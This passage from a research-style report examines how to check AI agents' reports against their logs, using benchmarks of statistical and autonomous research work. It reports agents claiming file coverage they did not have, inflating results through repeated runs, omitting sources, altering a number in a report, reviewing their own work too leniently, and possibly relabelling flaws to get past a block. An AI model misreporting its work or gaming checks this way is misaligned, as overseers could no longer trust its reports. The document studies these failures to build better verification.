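Such a program is better evidence than the agent's account. It searches the whole record, including early steps that a summary may have removed from the agent's context. It applies the same rule to every file, and nothing rewards it for reporting a complete review. An agent's report also leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports with logs in 5,115 real sessions. The median session had 59 actions and its report contained four claims, and on average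 a report referred to only 9.4% of the actions. Such omissions are reasonable for a summary, but they mean that a reader can't work out from the report what the agent covered.

Reading the report more carefully doesn't solve this. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) asked six models that are now old to open 50 files one at a time. None of the 60 sessions without added emphasis in the request followed the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it in all ten of its sessions, then handled the files in a batch each time. Shin later showed the text of some sessions, without the logs, to nine people with no special expertise. The majority of these readers correctly identified none of the 15 sessions that had followed the instruction. Language models given the same text chose correctly among three possible answers at most 60% of the time. Scoring from the tool-call logs was at least 95% accurate.

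Shin explains this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If $b$ is what the agent did, $y$ is the text of its report and $f(y)$ is any conclusion that a reader draws from the text alone, then

$$I(b; f(y)) \leq I(b; y),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A cleverer reader can't get more information about the agent's behaviour out of the text than the text contains. Shin concludes that no reader of the text alone can reliably detect the gap between promise and behaviour. That is right when honest and dishonest reports look alike. The inequality doesn't rule out informative reports, though, and the proof review in which Claude Opus 5 named its unread files told the reader a great deal.

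The program has to look for the text of each file in the tool results. If it only looked for file names in the agent's commands, it could wrongly count the 85 modules that GPT-5.6-terra compiled but never opened, and it could miss a file whose contents appeared in the results of a folder-wide search. The record must also come from software that the agent can't edit, or the program would in effect be checking the agent's own account.

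An agent could run this program on itself and get a reliable answer, but it may not run it, or may leave the result out of its report. The person who requested the review can prevent both problems by having the program run automatically when the agent tries to finish. The program can then send the agent back to the unopened files or add a line to the report, such as "175 of 221 files opened". Adding the line takes almost no effort and still lets the agent check only a sample of the files, as long as the reader is told.

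An agent made to return until the list is empty could satisfy the one-line rule by printing the first line of every file, which would count as 100% coverage. Measuring the share of lines read would catch this, but someone would have to decide how much is enough. A log file with a million nearly identical entries probably doesn't need to be read as thoroughly as the code that charges customers' cards.

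### What a file count leaves open

A coverage program would count a file as read even if the agent didn't notice what was wrong with it. Agents that had read every line needed to spot a planted defect still failed to report it about one time in six. In one security audit, GPT-5.6-terra read all four files containing defects but reported only two of the defects. The proof review may show how this happens. The researchers asked a model to sign off a single faulty proof. When it did, its report restated the faulty step in a corrected form without mentioning the change. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking what was on the page.

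Someone commissioning a large review could test whether the agent understood the files by planting a few known errors and counting how many it reports. This only measures how well the agent finds errors of that kind, and somebody has to remove the planted errors afterwards. Without such a test, a judge has to decide whether the agent understood the files.

A file count also can't show whether the list of files is complete. If a request names a folder, a program can make the list. If it asks for "all our contracts with this supplier", someone has to decide which documents belong on the list, and a contract left off because it was saved in the wrong folder won't be counted as missing. In the hospital example, the agent could read all six tabs of the spreadsheet and still have no records from the hospital across town.

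The requested scope can be too narrow even when the list is perfect. In one security audit of a billing service, GPT-5.6-luna read every line of all 100 files and found all four defects. It also noted that the infrastructure and runtime settings were outside the folder and unavailable to it. A coverage program would report full coverage with or without that note, but the person deciding whether the service is safe would need to know that nobody had looked at those settings.

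## Checking whether statistical assumptions hold

An agent can read every file in a folder and still apply a method whose assumptions don't hold. It should often be able to check these assumptions itself, because many have a standard test with a published threshold.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents act on the results of such checks. The benchmark has 97 tasks based on 15 industrial problems, eight of which follow real improvement projects. It is named after the five stages of a method that factories use to fix quality problems: define, measure, analyse, improve and control. The agent receives a business problem in plain language, with no mention of a statistical method. It requests data from a program one batch at a time, chooses its analyses from a list of 50, and hands in a log of what it computed and a report for the plant's quality manager. In 49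 tasks, a diagnostic test shows that the planned next analysis would be invalid, and the agent should stop or switch to a different one.

### When a gauge is good enough

Before a factory can study how much its parts vary, it has to know how much of the measured variation comes from the gauge. Workers find out by measuring the same parts several times. If $\sigma_{\text{gauge}}$ is the spread of repeated measurements of one part and $\sigma_{\text{parts}}$ is the real spread between parts, then

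$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{gauge}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{parts}}^2.$$

The benchmark takes its rule from a car-industry manual. A gauge is acceptable if $\sigma_{\text{gauge}}/\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is at most 30% and the gauge can distinguish at least five categories of part, such as five sizes. The usual formula for the number of categories is $1.41 \times \sigma_{\text{parts}}/\sigma_{\text{gauge}}$. Suppose the total spread is 10 micrometres:

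| Spread from the gauge | Share of total | Categories | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 micrometres | 20% | 6.9 | Continue |
| 2.9 micrometres | 29% | 4.7 | Stop |
| 4.0 micrometres | 40% | 3.2 | Stop |

If the gauge passes, the agent should use the production data to check that the process is stable, and then compute a capability index, which compares the spread of the process with the tolerance the parts have to meet. If the gauge fails, the agent should report the value that failed, say what the plant has to repair, and not analyze the production data until a new gauge study passes.

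With this formula, a gauge needs a share of about 27% or less to reach five categories, so the category condition is the stricter one. People also often skip it. In a private collection of 155 improvement projects, Peng and colleagues found that only 16 of 63 gauge studies had applied it. The benchmark's scoring is probably stricter than ordinary practice, but no person attempted the tasks, so there is no human score for comparison.

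The thresholds are conventions, and the manual warns against relying on the 30% limit alone. It also treats gauges between 10% and 30% as only conditionally acceptable, but the benchmark counts them as passes so that each task has one right answer.

### Pairs of tasks that differ only in the data

An agent that stopped at every diagnostic would never run an invalid analysis, but it would be useless. To distinguish good judgment from blanket caution, Peng and colleagues built several versions of the same task that differ only in the data. At 40 decision points, the condition holds in some versions and fails in others. Across these points, each agent faces 146 *go* decisions, where it should continue, and 52 *no-go* decisions, where it should stop or switch.

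Across 13 models, agents made the correct choice in 92% of go decisions (95% interval 86% to 97%) and 19% of no-go decisions (95% interval 8% to 30%). Individual models ranged from 10% to 25% on no-go decisions. No agent chose correctly in every version of more than 7 of the 40 decision points.

In 201 of their 548 wrong no-go decisions, the agents had computed and reported the failing diagnostic correctly. In 174 of the 201, the diagnostic appears before the forbidden analysis in the agent's log. The agent still may not have read the diagnostic before running the analysis, because one script can compute both and print them together. But it had both results when it wrote its report, and could have left out the invalid analysis. Most of the other errors followed a wrong or missing diagnostic, which is a problem with the check itself.

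In one case, inspectors on an electronics line accept or reject circuit boards by eye, and the plant must keep rejects at or below 2%. In a test, three inspectors judge the same 20 boards twice, and the agent compares their calls with an answer key using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The weakest inspector has to reach 0.60. The inspectors fail, the plant rewrites its criteria, and they take the test again.

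In one version of the task, the weakest inspector's kappa rises from 0.29 to 0.94, so the agent should go on to the production records. GPT-6 Astra did so and found a reject rate of 3.11%. In another version, kappa rises only from 0.46 to 0.55, so the agent should stop and recommend checking the boards with an instrument. GPT-6 Astra wrote that the new criteria had not made inspection reliable, but it requested the production records anyway and ran four more analyses. These gave a reject rate of 1.25%, which is well below the limit but relies on the judgments of inspectors who had failed the test. All 13 agents computed the failing kappa correctly and continued anyway.

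### Computing a result and relying on it

GPT-6 Astra qualified the 1.25% in its report. It began by telling the manager not to certify the reject rate, and it labelled the later figures as descriptive. The benchmark still counted the decision as wrong, because its scoring program checks only which analyses the agent ran.

To find out how often agents relied on invalid results, Peng and colleagues had experts review 60 decisions by 11 of the 13 agents, including 40 no-go decisions, without seeing the scores. The experts judged that a report acted on invalid evidence if it drew a conclusion that the failed diagnostic ruled out, or recommended an action based on such a conclusion. The researchers estimated that this happened in 47% of the no-go decisions that agents reached (31% to 61%). The program had marked 32 of the sampled no-go decisions wrong. In 17 of these, the report acted on invalid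 evidence. In the other 15, it withheld the result or used an alternative that the experts accepted.

The gap in accuracy between go and no-go decisions is much smaller when experts do the rating. In the same sample, the scoring program rated 90% of go decisions and 17% of no-go decisions correct, a gap of 73 percentage points, while the experts rated 75% and 50% correct, a gap of 25 points. The experts also found overclaiming in 6 of the 20 reports on go decisions, so some of what looks like an inability to stop may be a more general tendency to claim too much.

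The strict standard is still defensible, because a number in a report can later be repeated without its warning. In one reviewed report, the agent gave a capability index of 0.60 and cautioned against treating an unstable production run as one process. The project summary later presented the same 0.60 as a plain measure of performance, so a manager who read only the summary would not have seen the caution.

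A program can determine whether a forbidden analysis ran, but someone has to judge whether the report relied on it. Models were not very good at this judgment. Peng and colleagues gave three models the same questionnaire and the same 40 no-go decisions as the experts. The models found reliance on invalid evidence in 72%, 52% and 30% of the decisions, compared with an unweighted 45% for the experts.

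The fixed rules have limits too. The experts disagreed with the benchmark's answer on 5 of the 60 decisions. One was the circuit-board version in which the benchmark counted GPT-6 Astra's decision to continue as correct. The benchmark treats the production process as stable because no batch falls outside the control limits, which mark the range of ordinary variation, but most of the experts saw a trend across the batches and would have stopped to investigate. An agent can therefore apply the stated test correctly and still miss a problem that the test was not designed to find.

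### What permission to stop changed

Agents might continue because they assume that an unfinished project counts as a failure. Peng and colleagues therefore reran the tasks with an extra paragraph telling agents that stopping at a failed condition was a complete answer and that continuing past one would earn no credit. The top-ranked agent, GPT-6 Astra, rose from 23% to 79% on no-go decisions, but fell from 82% to 67% on go decisions across all 248 in the benchmark, not just those at the 40 paired points. No other agent reached 50% on no-go decisions, and DeepSeek-v4-pro stayed at 23%.

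The researchers then compared several instructions on 32 paired tasks, using the agent that had responded most to permission and the one that had responded least. Each agent attempted every task three times under each instruction:

| Instruction added | GPT-6 Astra, no-go | GPT-6 Astra, go | DeepSeek-v4-pro, no-go | DeepSeek-v4-pro, go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 81% | 19% | 78% |
| Permission to stop | 70% | 70% | 19% | 79% |
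| Permission, reworded | 70% | 73% | 28% | 82% |
| The rules for when an analysis is valid | 33% | 40% | 44% | 77% |
| The rules, plus automatic feedback on each reported value | 47% | 50% | 49% | 81% |

The two agents seem to have needed different instructions. GPT-6 Astra improved most when it was told it could stop, which suggests that it didn't need to be given the rules but treated finishing the task as required. DeepSeek-v4-pro improved when it was given the rules, with almost no loss on go decisions, but the same rules made GPT-6 Astra stop at many points where it should have continued. These explanations are tentative because they rest on only two agents and 32 tasks. The results more firmly support testing any such instruction on cases where continuing is right as well as on cases where it is wrong.

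Results were much better in a small extension to genetics, where the brief stated each rule and the consequence of failing it. Three GPT models made 62 of 72 no-go decisions correctly. When the researchers kept the thresholds but removed the consequences in a further comparison, correct first attempts fell from 20 to 17 out of 24. The entire drop came from decisions about whether differences in ancestry between the study groups could distort the result. These tasks differ from the industrial ones in several ways, so the wording of the brief may explain only part of the improvement.

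Software can also enforce some of these rules by withholding production data until the gauge passes. It can't do this when the diagnostic uses the same data as the analysis it is supposed to block, as with the stability check and the capability index.

### Choosing a valid test

In the industrial tasks, a published rule determines what follows from each diagnostic. In research, the agent often has to decide which test suits the data. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a benchmark for this with 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. The agent receives a question, a dataset and a description of the study, and must choose a method, report a p-value and say whether the evidence supports an effect at the usual threshold of 0.05. The reference answers come from rerunning published analyses or standard course material.

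GPT-5.4, an older model by now, reached the right conclusion 92.9% of the time on the easier tasks. On the harder ones, which need careful model choices or contain planted data problems, it was right 58.3% of the time. A coin toss would get 50%. A stricter score also required the p-value to be close to the reference on this scale:

$$z(p) = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p/2), \qquad |z(\hat{p}) - z(p^*)| < 0.5.$$

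Here $\hat{p}$ is the agent's p-value, $p^*$ is the reference, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If the reference is 0.01, anything between about 0.002 and 0.04 is close enough. GPT-5.4 met this standard on 30.5% of the harder tasks, so about half of its correct conclusions were based on a p-value that did not meet it.

In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test whether tumours with more mutations also contain a higher proportion of cancer cells. It noticed that a few extreme tumours dominate the data but, as in the factory tasks, did not act on the warning. It used linear regression, which is sensitive to extreme values, and reported a strong association. A test based on the tumours' rank order, which limits the influence of the extreme ones, showed no significant association.

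Targeted training helps somewhat. Miao and colleagues trained a small open model, Fisher-R1, on simulated datasets with known answers. They first showed it examples in which a stronger model inspected the data and checked assumptions before choosing a test, then rewarded it mainly for p-values close to the reference. The larger version, with 14 billion parameters, reached the right conclusion on 65.8% of the harder tasks, up from 51.5% for the model it was built on, and met the stricter standard on 33.0%, up from 23.7%. In one run of the smaller version over all 425 tasks, most remaining errors came from misspecifying the model or study design or from mishandling faulty data. The researchers found no cases where only the arithmetic was wrong.

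A mismatch with the reference doesn't always mean the agent was wrong, because more than one method can be defensible. Miao and colleagues left the choice of method out of the training reward for this reason. The scores therefore measure agreement with one respected analysis, which is good but imperfect evidence of validity.

### Repeating the whole analysis

Rerunning an analysis can show how much its conclusion depends on the agent's choices. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent built on GPT-5.2-Codex answer a yes-or-no question about each of 11 published datasets, on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The agent analysed each dataset 100 times with small changes that shouldn't matter, such as irrelevant extra columns or a hint that the answer was yes. It then analysed another 100 copies of each in which the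 researchers had also shuffled every column separately, destroying any real relationship between them.

The researchers applied two checks to the answers. The average answer on the real data had to be reliably above 50, and the answers on real data had to look different from those on shuffled data. They measured the overlap between the two sets of answers as

$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(f_{\text{real}}(x),\, f_{\text{shuffled}}(x)\big)\,dx,$$

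where each $f$ describes how often the agent gave each answer. An overlap of 0 means that the two sets are completely separate, and 1 means that they are identical. The researchers required a value below 0.2.

Five of the 11 datasets passed both checks. Rewolinski and colleagues report that a "yes" was poorly supported in the other six, but in five of those the agent's average answer was already a "no". The checks therefore added most on the remaining dataset, about California schools, where the agent's average answer was 55.8, a weak "yes", but the overlap with shuffled data was 0.28. The checks are also useful to someone who has run the agent only once, because on every dataset at least one run gave a "yes".

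Some runs found strong relationships in shuffled data. In some, the agent had misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it had tried several tests and chosen the one with the smallest p-value. Asking an agent how stable a conclusion is doesn't replace rerunning the analysis. A supervising agent read each analysis and predicted how often a repeat would give a more positive answer. Its predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

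The full procedure needs 200 runs per dataset, which is a lot for an everyday question. About five runs on the real data settled the classification for most datasets, but the three most ambiguous needed far more. An agent could start the runs itself, and the verdict would still count as outside review if someone else had fixed the thresholds in advance.

Independent analyses can also disagree when each one looks sound. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents built on four older models analyse three datasets in 4,946 runs overall. They fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, but let the agents choose everything else. A separate model audited the complete record of each run, checking among other things whether the agent had checked its assumptions and respected the study design, and passed 67% of the runs.

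Even the runs that passed produced estimates ranging from negative to positive for the link between how much television news people watch and how closely their policy views match their ideology. The agents had made different choices about which other variables to include, how to calculate uncertainty and whether to combine several election years.

The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between agents told to be sceptical and agents told to find support by any means. Those instructions were extreme, and describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The audit rejected 57% of the runs with the most biased instructions and 23% of those with neutral ones, which reduced the differences but did not remove them.

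More testing may not settle which of these analyses is best. One of the datasets concerns whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. An analyst could adjust for the position each player plays. This makes sense if defenders commit more fouls, but it could hide part of the bias if bias also influenced who became a defender. The choice depends on how players came to play their positions, and a table of players and red cards doesn't record that.

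### Assumptions that depend on how the data were collected

Most assumptions have one part that an agent can test with the data and another that depends on facts about how people collected them:

| Assumption | What the data can show | What depends on how people collected them |
|---|---|---|
| The measurements are trustworthy | Whether repeated measurements agree | Whether the production data came from the same gauge or inspectors, under the same criteria |
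| The process is stable | Whether recorded batches drift or jump | Whether the batches are in the order the plant made them |
| The observations are independent | Whether a patient number appears twice | Whether patients with different numbers share a household |
| Missing values don't distort the result | Whether people with missing values differ in other recorded ways | Whether the values are missing because of what they would have been |
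| The groups are comparable | Whether they differ in recorded characteristics | Whether chance decided who went into which group |

An agent can only partly check whether treatment groups are comparable, as one P-Bench task shows. The task uses a trial of telephone therapy for older people living alone in India. The data record which treatment each person received, and the study description says that researchers assigned the treatments at random. The agent can check whether the groups were similar at the start. A large difference would suggest that something went wrong, but similar groups don't prove that the assignment was random. The agent has to rely on the description for that, so its conclusion could be wrong if the description is inaccurate.

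The other task uses observational records from 2,396 colorectal tumours. Patients whose tumours had a mutation in the gene PTEN were less likely to have cancer that had spread, with a p-value of 0.015. An agent can choose the right regression and correctly report an association in these patients. To conclude that the mutation caused the difference, it would also need to know how doctors selected tumours for sequencing and what else distinguished the two groups. If two explanations produce identical data, no test on those data can distinguish them, which is the same limit Sosa and Betancourt proved for question-data fit.

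Repeated runs don't remove this limit. In the hospital example, shuffling the spreadsheet would break the link between the start of the programme and the number of readmissions. An agent would probably find a fall in the real data and none in the shuffled data, so its conclusion would pass both checks that Rewolinski and colleagues used. But the patients who went to the hospital across town would still be missing from every run. The researchers warn that a conclusion can be both stable and biased.

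An agent can still say which assumptions it could not test. GPT-6 Astra did this well in the circuit-board version where the inspectors passed their second test. It noted that its analysis assumed the boards were independent, and that the data did not show whether the production records came from before or after the plant rewrote its criteria. If the records came from before the rewrite, the inspectors were still using the criteria that had failed, and the 3.11% reject rate is unreliable. The quality manager may be able to find out by looking up the date of the rewrite.

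## Checking whether a research report matches the work done

An agent's code, logs and data are usually still in the folder where it worked, so it can easily check its research report against them. The report may describe work the agent didn't do. Even if the agent did the work, its conclusions may go beyond what it tested.

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 complete research projects that agents carried out without human help.

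### A hundred research questions and eight agents

The researchers began with 5,878 published papers. They dropped those that needed laboratory work or private data or that described a simple lookup, and wrote 100 tasks in seven scientific fields. In 70 tasks, the agent receives an open question and a summary of what scientists believed before the paper appeared, but not the paper's method or findings. One question is whether the soil carbon that volcanic ash buries can outweigh the carbon dioxide that the eruption releases. In the other 30, the agent must beat a score, such as the best published result on predicting what a protein does.

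Eight models each attempted every task once, with a four-hour limit. They worked in the command-line tools Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and took an average of 92 steps. The agent had to plan a study, look up earlier research, run an experiment, interpret the results and write a paper. It then had to reread the paper as a sceptical peer reviewer and add a section naming the argument's weakest point and the evidence that would change the verdict.

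### Sorting and counting the failures

Experts read complete runs, including the code and data, and wrote down every failure they saw without using a checklist. They grouped similar failures, split groups that mixed different kinds, and continued until further runs produced no new kinds. This gave them 45 failure patterns. Three experts then independently labelled the same 50 runs and refined the definitions over five rounds, until they agreed closely.

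The researchers used a judge model, Claude Opus 5, for the full set of 800. It worked as an agent in a fresh session for each run and could open the code, logs and data and rerun short calculations. It first described each problem in its own words, citing a file name, log line or number as evidence. A second pass matched each problem to one of the 45 patterns, or to none.

To test the judge, Fei and colleagues compared its labels with the experts' on the 50 runs. They measured agreement with kappa, the statistic that the circuit-board task used for inspectors:

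$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of decisions on which the judge and the experts agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks a pattern as present. Correcting for chance matters because most patterns are absent from most runs, so a judge that never marked anything would still agree with the experts most of the time. The judge and the experts agreed on 92.1% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.75. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 68%, and the kappa means that the observed agreement was three quarters of the way from there to 100%.

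The same model did worse when it received only the transcript and had to answer in a single call. It agreed with the experts on 84.6% of decisions (kappa 0.53) and found 63.5% of the failures they had marked, while the judge that could open the files found 80.7%. That judge also had a detailed rubric and many more steps, so file access may not explain the whole difference.

The judge's counts are rough, so the percentages below are better for comparing patterns with each other than as exact rates. The experts had used the same 50 runs to sharpen the definitions, so agreement on new runs is probably a little lower. The researchers don't report agreement for individual patterns. They also told the judge to find 25 to 40 problems in each run. A program normally rejected analyses with fewer than 28, and a retry had to contain at least five more problems than the failed attempt. These requirements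 could have led the judge to include minor faults. Going by the validation figures, the experts marked about 11 patterns per run in the sample, while the judge averaged 16 per run across all 800. The sample may have been unusual, or the judge may have been too harsh.

### What the agents got wrong

Crashes, malformed files and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the failures that the judge recorded. These five patterns bear directly on validity:

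| Failure pattern | Share of runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found a serious flaw in its own review and left it uncorrected | 82.5% | Claude Opus 4.8 noted that its control had to come out at zero because of how it had set up the simulation, but kept the contrast with that zero as its main result |
| The method does not support the conclusion | 77.5% | Claude Sonnet 5 counted how often three keywords appeared in the same documents and concluded that researchers study the three topics in isolation |
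| The agent described a method that it did not implement | 72.1% | Gemini 3.5 Flash described an advanced calculation of the gravity between two orbiting bodies, but its code used a hand-written approximation |
| The experiment does not test the hypothesis | 52.5% | The question called for a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly people in two groups fall ill, but Gemini 3.5 Flash simulated patients without any record of time |
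| The agent did not vet its data | 22.4% | Gemini 3.5 Flash cited 10 to 100 picomolar as the normal level of free zinc in a cell, but its simulated healthy cell had 0.46, which inflated every increase it reported |

Some of these faults are much easier to see than others. Anyone who can read the code can discover that the advanced gravity calculation is missing. The keyword study correctly reported that 29 documents mentioned all three topics, compared with about 51 expected by chance. The fault is in inferring a gap in the research from these numbers. Papers on narrow topics tend to cluster, so three narrow terms will often appear together less than chance predicts, even if there is no gap. A reviewer has to think of this alternative explanation to notice the fault.

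The judge also found overclaiming in 78.1% of runs, meaning that the agent ran an experiment but concluded more than it showed. Fei and colleagues treat this separately from reporting work that never happened. MiniMax-M3 tested a method that guides a robot arm to pick objects out of a bin. To save computing time, it used images of 64 by 64 pixels where the original researchers had used 4,056 by 3,040, and trained for 12 rounds instead of 139. Its version failed on all 50 test bins. The agent declared the hypothesis false "in its strong form", although it had itself listed the differences from the original setup and the original paper reports success rates of 82% to 91%. The experiment supported only the conclusion that a drastically reduced version doesn't work.

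Simulations cause a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 5 modelled 400 farmers who dealt with either private buyers or cooperatives. It set payment reliability at 0.72 for the buyers and 0.9 for the cooperatives, and gave the cooperatives more stable contracts. It then found that the two differed in how well they included farmers. The statistics were careful and the code was open, but the result followed from numbers the agent had chosen. As the agent noted in its own review, the result therefore applied to the simulation and not to real farmers.

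Checking whether a conclusion goes beyond its evidence is partly mechanical. Next to each conclusion, an agent can list the data, conditions and sample behind it from its files. It can then narrow the conclusion to match, or explain why the result should hold more widely. How good that explanation needs to be depends on the subject. A physicist can generalise from one sample of pure copper to all pure copper, but one patient isn't enough for a doctor to draw conclusions about all patients. No fixed rule covers both cases, so a judge needs to assess the explanation.

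### A forecast that beat a broken baseline

In one run, an agent had to test whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a deep neural network. It did much of the work well. It downloaded real energy data, trained on earlier periods and tested on later ones, and kept information from the test period out of data preparation. It then compared two simple models with an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, and reported that the better simple model's error was 22.4% lower than the LSTM's.

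The LSTM had barely learned anything. A standard measure of a forecast is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_t$ is the actual load at time $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast and $\bar{y}$ is the average load. A perfect forecast scores 1, and always forecasting the average scores 0. The LSTM scored 0.076, while the agent itself noted that such models typically score above 0.6. A model that beats this LSTM may be good, or it may just be less bad.

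In its peer-review section, the agent wrote that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and that the main finding was "therefore uninterpretable", but it did not revise the rest of the paper. The abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure, so someone who read only the abstract would see a claim that the agent had already rejected.

The agent could have retrained the LSTM. It could also have added a persistence forecast, which assumes that the next value will equal the last one and takes about a line of code. If the simple model couldn't beat that forecast, it would be of little use even if it beat the LSTM. Even without another experiment, the agent could have rewritten the abstract to say that the comparison was inconclusive.

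Another agent, MiniMax-M3, compared two forecasting models unfairly, and the flaw was visible in its code. It reported an average error of 5.95% for a simple model and 48.79% for an LSTM. But it had given only the simple model past values of the quantity being forecast, including the value from one hour earlier. The code included a comment that these values went "to the shallow model only". The agent later found that the value from one hour earlier was the strongest predictor, but still concluded that deep models were unnecessary.

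### Accurate numbers in a misleading write-up

A report can mislead even when every number in it matches the files. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research organisation Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to develop a new technique for training a language model further after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a human technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjustment for how much it slowed training.

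Both agents inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If an unchanged method's scores follow a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of two runs will beat the method's true mean by $0.56\sigma$ on average, the best of five by $1.16\sigma$ and the best of ten by $1.54\sigma$.

The transcripts show that both agents knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention reruns at all. Both agents also described their techniques in detail without making clear that the techniques did little, and they barely acknowledged existing work, though their reasoning showed they had used it. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups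 were not directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already existed, or both.

A program that looked up every reported score in the logs would have found a match. To catch the omission, a reviewer has to start with the logs and ask what a reader would need to know. A program can do part of this, such as counting the training runs and printing the number beside the best score. Deciding which of hundreds of logged actions belong in the report is harder to automate, since even an honest report leaves most of them out. Omissions were also common in AutoResearchEval, where Fei and colleagues found that agents left out a critical limitation in 62.2% of runs.

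GPT-6 Astra came out later, and its training data probably included the human paper. It built its method from a partial copy of the human technique and did not mention the source, although it had searched the starting code for the technique's name. Someone who read only the report could have thought the method was new.

### Comparing the report with the files

Fei and colleagues argue that different failures need different remedies. An agent or its software can catch a mismatch between the report and the files by comparing them. When the agent has already diagnosed a flaw, the software can block the report until the result or the claim changes. But if the agent never considers a second hypothesis, the run contains nothing to compare with the first. The researchers did not test any of these remedies, so their evidence for them is limited to the failures in the recorded runs.

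Checking a report against the work done should work best for numbers. In one run, GPT-5 mini reported that removing half of a small neural network's connections reduced its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The run's results file gave 1,191.4 for that network, the same as before the change. The agent had halved the figure while writing the report. A program that required every number in the report to point to a value in a results file would have caught this.

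A method section is harder to check because the checker has to understand both the description and the code. The agent that did the work is a poor choice of checker. In another benchmark, *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), reviewers found that agents had been too lenient in 58 of 64 assessments of their own work. In AutoResearchEval, MiniMax-M3 miscalculated statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, and then praised that calculation in its review as the paper's strongest contribution.

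Fei and colleagues expect stronger models to keep making unsupported claims, because agents can already compare a report with their files but aren't required to. The eight models they studied did make such claims at similar rates. Newer results suggest that the choice of model matters more than those rates imply. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a further analysis of the same 135 papers, describes an integrity test that a paper can fail if its numbers don't come from the saved results, or if its code doesn't do what the method section describes. Only 21 papers passed. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of those, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four, while the other six agents had none. The judge was also GPT-6 Astra, so it may have favoured its own work, but such bias probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 11 passes out of 15 and none.

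Comparing the report with the files also doesn't catch an invalid method that the agent reports honestly. One AutoResearchEval task required agents to learn from examples how to solve a family of equations. An agent noticed that the instructions contained the exact solution to one of them, submitted that formula and never read the training data. Its error was close to zero, and it openly explained what it was doing. Fei and colleagues think that in such cases something outside the agent's control should check whether the method supports the conclusion. Models are getting better at judging this. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well models find errors in policy-evaluation papers. In July 2026, one model found 99% of the errors in a set of papers with a single error each. The best models eighteen months earlier had found about 30%.

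### Blocking a report that the agent has already faulted

The second remedy would have helped with the energy forecast, where the agent had written down the problem but nothing required it to change the abstract. The 82.5% figure suggests this is common. The instructions asked agents to hedge their conclusion if the evidence was weak and to append a critique, but not to revise the paper afterwards. The figure therefore doesn't show that agents resist correcting themselves, and an explicit request to revise might fix many of these reports without any blocking.

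The figure also depends on what counts as a serious flaw. Every agent had to name a weakest point, and even a sound study has one. Fei and colleagues treat their rates for this group of patterns as less certain because the judge had to assess the agent's reasoning rather than point to a file.

Software can block a flawed report only if the agent's review includes a verdict the software can read. For example, the agent could label each flaw "fatal" or "minor", and the software could reject the report while any fatal flaw remained. The agent could then get past the block by changing "fatal" to "minor" without fixing the flaw, so the software would have to save the first label and send any change to another reviewer. An agent that expected a harsh review to block its report might also write a more lenient one from the start.

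Blocking can only force an agent to deal with flaws it has found. The judge recorded that agents missed a critical flaw during their final review in 502 of the 800 runs, and that they found one but left it uncorrected in 660. At least 362 runs (45%) therefore had both problems. In those runs, even a perfect block would have let the missed flaw through.

### When the agent never considered another hypothesis

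Outside checks may be able to catch a missing hypothesis. Fei and colleagues' main example is a study of how batteries age. Qwen3.7-Max found the original paper, which diagnosed ageing by fitting curves to voltage data. The agent considered working from data too, decided it had no suitable dataset, and built a physical simulation that answered a different question. In its review, the agent criticised a detail of the simulation but didn't ask whether this was the right question.

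The better approach was already in the record, because the instructions required every agent to name at least one alternative and explain why it chose a different approach. A reviewer could have gone back to that decision and asked whether a dataset existed. Reviewers can do this with little effort, even if the agent never followed up on the idea.

If the alternative explanation appears nowhere in the run, it has to come from outside it. One option is to give a second agent the question without the first agent's plan, then compare their hypotheses. The comparison can reveal a missing idea only if the second agent thinks of something new, and two agents with similar training may settle on the same explanation. A specialist who knows the field's usual rival explanations might do better. In the battery study, the judge had an advantage over either kind of reviewer because it had information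 about what the published paper had measured, which nobody has when the question is new.

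## Checking where data came from and whether it is right

A report can match every file in the agent's folder and still be wrong, because a tool may have put a false number in one of the files. Agents get much of their data from search engines, databases and other programs. They usually see only what these programs return, which is often not enough to check where the data came from.

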